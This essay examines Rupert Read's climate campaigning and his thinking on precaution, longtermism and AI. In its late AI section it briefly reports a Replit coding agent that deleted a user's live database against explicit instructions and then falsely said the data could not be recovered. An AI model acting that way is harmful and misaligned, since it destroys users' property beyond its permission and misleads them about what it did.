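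Read says on his website that he founded the Climate Majority Project in 2022. The week before its public launch in June 2023, Holder reported in *Climate Majority* that it had the support of household names from politics, business and culture. Read's "I founded" gives too little credit to his colleagues. His co-director, Liam Kavanagh, wrote the organisation's book with him, and Rosie Bell co-wrote its first report with them. According to IndiePubs' description, the book, *The Climate Majority Project* (2024), argues that a successful climate movement has to be both radical and moderate.

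The Climate Majority Project now campaigns in schools for climate teaching to come with emotional support, and encourages businesses to ask for stricter regulation under the slogan "Regulate Us. Better." It has a working group on insurance, an incubator for new projects and an alliance of groups that help people cope with climate distress. Its community campaign, SAFER, takes its name from that first report, *Strategic Adaptation for Emergency Resilience*. The Morning Star reported that Read, Bell and Kavanagh aimed it at "soft denial", the comfortable belief that leaders have the problem under control and will find a policy or technology just in time.

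### What the evidence says about radical flanks

The best-known test of the radical flank effect in British climate politics concerns Just Stop Oil, a small group that disrupted traffic, sport and museums to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the results in Nature Sustainability in 2024 as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. Social Change Lab, the research group that ran the survey, knew in advance that protesters would climb the gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week in November 2022. YouGov questioned 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards.

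Over that fortnight the share who said they supported the goals of Friends of the Earth, a long-established and law-abiding group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, an increase equivalent to about two million people. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to warm most towards Friends of the Earth. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) quotes the headline figures as evidence that disruption works, but the fund pays for disruptive protest and so has an interest in that conclusion.

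The protests probably caused only part of the rise. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with a 0.09-point gain in support for Friends of the Earth. Greater awareness therefore accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support, or roughly a third. The survey had no control group, and a UN climate conference was in the news throughout the same week. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies. If anything, it was associated with slightly less, especially among people whose initial support for Friends of the Earth was low, though this could be chance.

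Other studies have not found the effect. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, an experiment with a control condition, exposure to extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for measures such as a carbon tax, and did not increase support for a more moderate group. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which such protests put people off the activists but not off the wider movement. A survey experiment by Joly also found that people disliked obstruction but did not change their minds about its goals.

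The M25 study gives modest support to Read's 2021 claim that radicals make room for moderates. It is harder to reconcile with a Guardian article in which he called Just Stop Oil's tactics "counterproductive". Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) cite that article in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* and conclude that, on public opinion, the group was neither effective nor counterproductive. Only 16% of people viewed it favourably, and just 17 of 250 in a small survey could say roughly what it wanted, but concern about climate change hardly changed. Read's criticism is stronger if he means that the group harmed protest itself, since ministers used Just Stop Oil to justify harsher laws.

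None of these studies tests whether a moderate flank would achieve more. People who tell a pollster they like Friends of the Earth won't necessarily organise their workplaces. The Fabian Society cites the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that campaigns succeed more often when their participants are numerous and diverse. This supports Read, though Chenoweth's best-known examples are attempts to overthrow governments. But a moderate flank also has to get noticed. Berglund and colleagues point to "the Big One", a lawful march that Extinction Rebellion held in April 2023. It drew at least a hundred times as many people as the largest Just Stop Oil protest, yet newspapers gave more space to Just Stop Oil that month.

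The Climate Majority Project also needs most people to care about climate change. In Berglund's survey, 82% of people agreed that it was an important issue, including 74% of those who had voted Conservative in 2019. But King's College London's *UK's sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies* (2026) reports that the share of the public who want Britain to reach net zero emissions before 2050 fell from 54% in 2021 to 29%, while the share who see no need for the 2050 deadline, or for any target, rose from 9% to 26%.

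### Climate Popularism

The project responded to this decline with *Climate Popularism*, which Read wrote with the former Green leader Caroline Lucas and launched on 15 October 2026. Read and Lucas (2025) had promised a report under that name in February 2025, in *We need to mobilise a genuine mass movement against eco-catastrophe*. In *It's time for climate populism*, Lucas and Read interpreted Donald Trump's election victory as a rejection of remote, technocratic politics more than a sign of deeper division, and appealed to an "exhausted majority" tired of political anger. They use "popularism" to mean a politics that attends to everyday grievances, as populists do, but does not look for enemies.

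Their main proposal is an adaptation programme that central government would fund and local people would shape. It includes insulating homes, which would cut bills and create skilled jobs, along with natural flood defences, local food growing and training. People who accept wind or solar power near their homes could buy the electricity at close to cost price. Citizens' assemblies would have a larger role. In *The Hard Right is Coming for Climate Politics*, Read (2026) adds that workers in declining industries need protection and new jobs, and that the places most exposed to damage should get investment first.

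Read and the CMP lead with adaptation because people can see a flooded street but not carbon dioxide. In *Adaptation*, written with the CMP, Read (2026) says that talk of "a colourless, odourless gas" and distant targets has not moved the public. He expects preparing for damage to make the danger real to people and so increase support for cutting emissions. He also thinks the far right will exploit the coming shortages and floods by blaming migrants if other parties ignore them. Some fear adaptation means giving up, but he replies that every fraction of a degree is still worth fighting for. His prediction about support for emissions cuts needs testing, since people who feel safer behind better defences might equally lose interest in cutting emissions.

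The centre-left think tank IPPR makes a similar case for putting adaptation first in *Adapt or die*, which draws on a poll of 3,000 voters. Others on the left want more confrontation. In *Eco-populism or barbarism?*, the economist James Meadway (2026) praises Zack Polanski, who became Green leader in 2025, for demanding that fossil fuel companies pay for the damage from wildfires. Read evidently respects Meadway, whom he makes chancellor in his thrutopian scenario. But a policy of making oil companies pay has an obvious opponent, and it is a more direct answer to who will fund the flood defences than an appeal to common ground.

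The press was friendly to the report but often more interested in the Green Party's quarrels. BusinessGreen's *'It must start where people are'* (2026) suggested in its headline that the idea could "break the grip of right-wing parties". Kavanagh said at the launch, which Tilleray (2026) posted as a podcast in *Climate Popularism*, that the Guardian had already run two articles on the report. In *Invite*, Read (2026) quotes a Guardian column that urged the Greens to adopt the report's approach and contrasted it with Polanski's. Read disliked the critical headline, but the New Statesman quoted him and Lucas as saying that the party's style over the past year "has tended to be polarising".

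The promise of a lower cost of living may be harder to keep than the example of insulation suggests. In *The case for 'Climate Popularism'* (Resilience, 2026), Read attacks the Labour government for postponing a rise in fuel tax, calling the delay "pseudo-populist economic illiteracy". He argues that cheap fuel encourages people to burn more of it just as the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz is making it scarce. That may be sound economics, but drivers would pay the higher tax immediately, and many would wait years for their homes to be insulated.

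## From the precautionary principle to AI

Read's climate campaigning rests on a view of risk that he helped to set out before he joined Extinction Rebellion and later applied to artificial intelligence. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strict form of the precautionary principle. They argue that if an action might do severe harm to health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and its supporters must provide the proof. Governments had agreed to a milder principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that they should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental damage.

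A rule this strict would be absurd for ordinary risks, so the authors apply it only to ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who loses all his money, for example, can't keep playing to win it back. The authors are concerned with collective ruin, such as human extinction or the end of life across the planet. For lesser harms, they accept cost-benefit analysis.

### Why small risks of ruin add up

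Suppose an action carries a 0.1% chance of ruin. The chance of surviving it 1,000 times is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of ruin is about 63%. After 5,000 exposures it is over 99%. Each risk looks reasonable on its own, and anyone who accepts one has no obvious reason to refuse the next. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

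That claim goes further than the arithmetic supports. Ruin becomes near-certain only if people keep taking the risk and it doesn't shrink fast enough. If the risk started at 0.1% and halved with each exposure, the total could never exceed 0.2%. And a 0.1% risk taken only once remains 0.1%. But the calculation is a good reason to judge the policy of taking such risks as a whole, because a society that approves them one at a time will never consider their combined risk.

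The authors have another argument, which does not depend on taking the risk repeatedly. Because ruin is permanent, they count its harm as infinite. Any nonzero probability of infinite harm gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

This invites the standard objection that the principle forbids everything, since crossing the road and never leaving the house are both dangerous. The authors reply that a death on the road does not spread to other people, who may even take more care because of it. They also consider the possibility that scratching your nose could set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth. They put the chance at practically zero, because life has survived trillions of small natural variations over three billion years.

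This is sensible, but it doesn't fit the argument from infinite harm, because "practically zero" times infinity is still infinity. Inaction could also end in ruin, since a society that gives up a technology might later need it against a pandemic. With a possible infinite loss on both sides, the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. The principle makes more sense as advice to choose the course with the lowest chance of ruin. The University of East Anglia's *Are some risks just too big to take?*, an account of Read's research, is closer to this version because it applies the ban only where some alternative avoids the existential risk.

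### Modified crops and nuclear power

Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to risks that are both systemic and fat-tailed. A risk is systemic if the harm can spread through a whole system, and fat-tailed if one extreme event can outweigh all the others. Wealth, for example, has a fat-tailed distribution, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion.

The authors exempt nuclear power on a modest scale from the precautionary principle. An accident can devastate a region, but engineers have studied the danger closely and the damage stays limited, so governments can sensibly compare costs and benefits. The authors would apply the principle only if nuclear power expanded so far that the threat was no longer local. They also exempt vaccines.

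They put genetically modified crops in the other category because the crops can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can remove the new genes. Almost everyone also eats them. In 2014 they made up almost 90% of American maize and 94% of soybeans. Farmers have always altered plants by selective breeding, but slowly and in many separate places, so a harmful variety tended to die out where it arose. An engineer who puts a fish gene into a tomato skips that slow, local testing, and growers can then plant the result over vast areas.

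Defenders of genetically modified crops point to their safety record. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was riskier to health than food from conventional ones. Read and his co-authors had already answered this kind of argument by comparing it to Russian roulette, where surviving one round doesn't make the gun safe. Even many harmless years cannot establish that a technology is safe if the feared disaster is very rare, though a single disaster would show that it isn't.

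They are right that a short record has limits, but anything new has a short record. They need to show that modified crops could cause ruin, but they mostly show that the crops could spread. They explain how a gene might escape into the wild, but not how it would then make an ecosystem collapse, let alone all ecosystems. Their example of agricultural disaster is the Irish potato famine, which killed about a million people but involved an unmodified crop and did not spread worldwide. The famine is a better argument against planting one variety everywhere, which they also oppose, than against genetic engineering.

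They also do not accept that modified crops are needed to prevent hunger, which they blame on bad economic and agricultural policy. They note that the United States was using more than 40% of its maize, enough to feed two-thirds of a billion people, to make ethanol. They compare growing modified crops to prevent famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. But the analogy assumes that modified crops carry a comparable danger, which is the point in dispute.

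### Acting without scientific confidence

Read's own addition was to connect precaution with Wittgenstein. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read uses Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* to argue against demanding scientific evidence before acting. Wittgenstein considers statements such as "The Earth has existed for more than fifty years". No experiment could establish this, because anyone setting up the experiment would already be relying on it. Science therefore depends on certainties that scientists have not proved, and Read infers that a lack of scientific proof is not always a defect.

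Read uses the same idea to answer the charge that precaution would leave us paralysed by every conceivable threat. Precaution, like inquiry, can begin only if we take a great deal for granted. Someone who won't get out of bed in case the floor has vanished overnight is not being careful. This reply works for absurd threats, but people rarely argue about those, and we can't use *On Certainty* to decide whether a genetically modified crop might ruin an ecosystem. Read also suggests that the precautionary principle may itself be one of our basic certainties, which is hard to accept when so many reasonable people reject it.

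His argument about climate sceptics is better. Sceptics say that climate models are unreliable and that we should wait for better ones. Read answers, much as he does in *This Civilisation Is Finished*, that unreliable models make the case for action stronger. As an illustration, if the central forecast is 3°C of warming and the possible outcomes form a bell curve with a standard deviation, or typical error, of half a degree, the chance of more than 5°C is about 1 in 30,000. If the typical error is a full degree, the chance rises to about 1 in 44. A sceptic might object that the models overestimate warming and lower the central figure to 2°C, but with a typical error of one degree the chance is still about 1 in 740, far higher than the original 1 in 30,000. To escape the argument, the sceptic has to be confident that warming will be low, but sceptics say modellers aren't entitled to that sort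 of confidence.

Read claims that precaution alone would justify cutting emissions, even without climate models. But he also says that science must indicate a real possibility of very great harm, not just a logical one. So he depends on scientists to identify the danger, although they need not estimate its probability before anyone acts.

He returned to the subject in 2017 in "The Precautionary Principle Under Fire", an article written with Tim O'Riordan, an environmental scientist at East Anglia. He had also begun to apply the principle outside environmental policy. According to the University of East Anglia, he worked with the National Audit Office and the Bank of England's banking regulator on bringing precaution into their work. In the 2008 financial crisis, local failures spread because banks were so closely connected and so alike. A precautionary regulator would require the inventors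 of exotic financial products to show that the products are safe, and would put barriers between institutions to keep failures local. Read generalises this idea as a "second-order" precautionary principle, under which we should arrange things so that we seldom face dangers that call for the original principle.

### From robots to longtermism

Read first wrote about automation as an environmental problem. In a letter to the Observer, *Rise of the robots will harm the Earth as well as humans*, Read (2016) complained that people who feared for their jobs were overlooking how much energy robots use. He predicted that within five years computer parts would be so small that quantum effects would interfere with them, and that further gains in computing power would need much more energy. Computing power kept growing after those five years, though data centres came to use far more electricity.

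That December he went further, forecasting "Peak Robot" in *The Rise of the Robot*. He expected the number of robots to peak within 20 years if people chose to live within the planet's limits, or within 50 if they didn't, as the supply of energy and materials broke down. He thought clever people worried about a robot apocalypse would do better to worry about runaway climate change or reckless genetic engineering.

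Supporters of automation told Read that robots would save resources because they need neither sleep nor holidays. He replied that the workers robots replace will still eat and take holidays, so the robots' consumption is added to theirs. This is a good answer to the point about holidays, but it doesn't show that total consumption must rise. A robot might use less energy than the commuting, heating and lighting that the worker's job required.

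Read came to AI itself through his quarrel with longtermism, the view that the very long-run future should be a key moral priority, or even the overriding one. He cares deeply about future generations and had proposed a political institution to protect them. But *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed ‘long-termism’* argues that a group of wealthy technology enthusiasts has captured the idea. They treat climate breakdown as a minor issue because they don't expect it to kill everyone, and they look for safety in more technology and surveillance. His example is the "freedom tag", a device described by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that would monitor its wearer all day for signs of a plot to destroy humanity. Read thinks Bostrom meant it as a serious proposal for everyone, but Bostrom had presented it as something the world might need if a technology ever let small groups cause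 mass destruction, not as a policy for today.

Read prefers "the deliberate reduction of our techno-power", as he puts it in *Is “longtermism” the cure or the sickness?*. He wants smaller, more local economies in which citizens decide democratically which technologies to develop.

In 2023 he applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. He wrote *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* with Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who had become one of the movement's fiercest critics. They agree with longtermists that trying to build AGI is dangerous, but a crucial part of their reason is that the attempt distracts people from climate breakdown and may worsen it. They complain that longtermists want to steer the technology and never consider giving it up. They propose moratoriums, following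 the computer scientist Bill Joy, who argued in 2000 that the safest response to some technologies was not to develop them. Joy cited the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. These precedents are encouraging but imperfect, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the biological weapons treaty, and AI has far more civilian uses than nerve gas.

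The essay also raises a problem for Read's earlier work. Read and Torres quote with approval the political scientist Joseph Nye's warning that if the future has almost infinite value, no risk to it is ever acceptable, and future generations become dictators over the present one. But the 2014 paper relies on much the same reasoning when it counts ruin as an infinite harm because of "the value placed on a future that ceases to exist". Read uses the value of the future only to justify refraining from building new things, whereas longtermists may use it to justify building them. His version is more cautious, but people can also suffer from what a society refuses to build, and an infinite stake in the future would give their losses no weight.

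### "Stupid AI"

Read's fullest statement on AI is the abstract of *What is to be done?*, a keynote he gave at the University of Vienna in September 2024. He doubts on philosophical and ecological grounds that anyone will build a real superintelligence, and denies that existing systems deserve to be called intelligent. He writes that they have less purpose of their own than an amoeba and no "actual purchase on the physical world". He sees no prospect of this changing until researchers give up their "obsession" with large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots.

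He nevertheless considers AI "immensely dangerous" because it is not intelligent. He thinks "stupid AI" could destroy or greatly diminish humanity by speeding up the polycrisis, in which several global crises make one another worse. He lists disinformation, polarisation, accidental nuclear war, financial collapse, dangerous synthetic biology and high energy use as dangers. He also fears personalised deepfakes and a slow erosion of human relationships. He thinks people exaggerate the danger that AI will consciously cause such crises and underestimate the danger from those who profit from AI. He credits Torres and Daniel Schmachtenberger, who lectures on global catastrophic risk, as influences. He calls it insane that AI is largely unregulated, and looks to political action and transformative adaptation.

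The comparison with an amoeba concerns what counts as a purpose, so no test of performance could settle it. An amoeba has to feed itself to stay alive, so some things are good or bad for it, whereas a language model gets its aims from its training and its users and loses nothing if it fails. Although that difference is real, evolution shaped the amoeba's behaviour much as training shapes a model's, and a chess program will capture an opponent's queen even though it has nothing at stake. AI systems' lack of intrinsic purpose therefore offers little reassurance about what they will do.

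Read's claim about purchase on the world is empirical, and it looks weaker now than when he made it. METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it found that this time had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. It has since grown much longer. The tasks mostly involve software, so completing them doesn't prove that a model understands physical things. But their answers can be checked, and a model that was merely hallucinating would fail them.

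More direct evidence that AI systems can affect the world came in July 2025, when a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live business database belonging to a user, the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company moved to separate test databases from live ones. Agents like this are built on language models, although Read had expected that researchers would have to abandon such models before AI could affect the world.

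The deletion fits part of his account, since a system can do unwanted things without any conscious plan. It fits less well with his emphasis on the people who profit, because Replit had nothing to gain from the deletion and a company with no interest in profit could have suffered the same failure. So regulators would need to test and contain the systems as well as restrain the companies.

Read's case for restraint doesn't need either of his claims about what AI lacks. Under the 2014 principle, the case depends on whether AI could cause irreversible harm that spreads through the whole system. Enormous numbers of people now use copies of a few models, so a single flaw can appear everywhere at once, as it can in a field planted with one crop variety. The technology also has almost no track record. If AI turns out to be intelligent, with aims that conflict with ours, the argument for caution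 becomes stronger. Read would do better to say that AI is dangerous whether or not it is intelligent.

But the principle does not cover everything on his list. Societies have recovered from the serious damage done by polarisation and disinformation, so under the principle governments may weigh these harms against AI's benefits. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics could more plausibly cause ruin. If AI makes either more likely, it belongs among the existential technologies, whose failure or misuse could end civilisation or cripple it permanently. Developers would then have to show with near-certainty that their systems were safe. They cannot do that while they are unable to predict reliably what their systems will do, so the strict principle leads to something like the moratorium Read and Torres wanted.

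One can reach a more modest conclusion without reversing the burden of proof. The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He treats this as an ordinary safety rule and thinks that even well-qualified commentators on AI have neglected it. The rule does not depend on harms being infinite or on any view about whether machines have purposes. It would not by itself justify a moratorium, but it would justify demanding tests and limits from developers even if disaster is unlikely.
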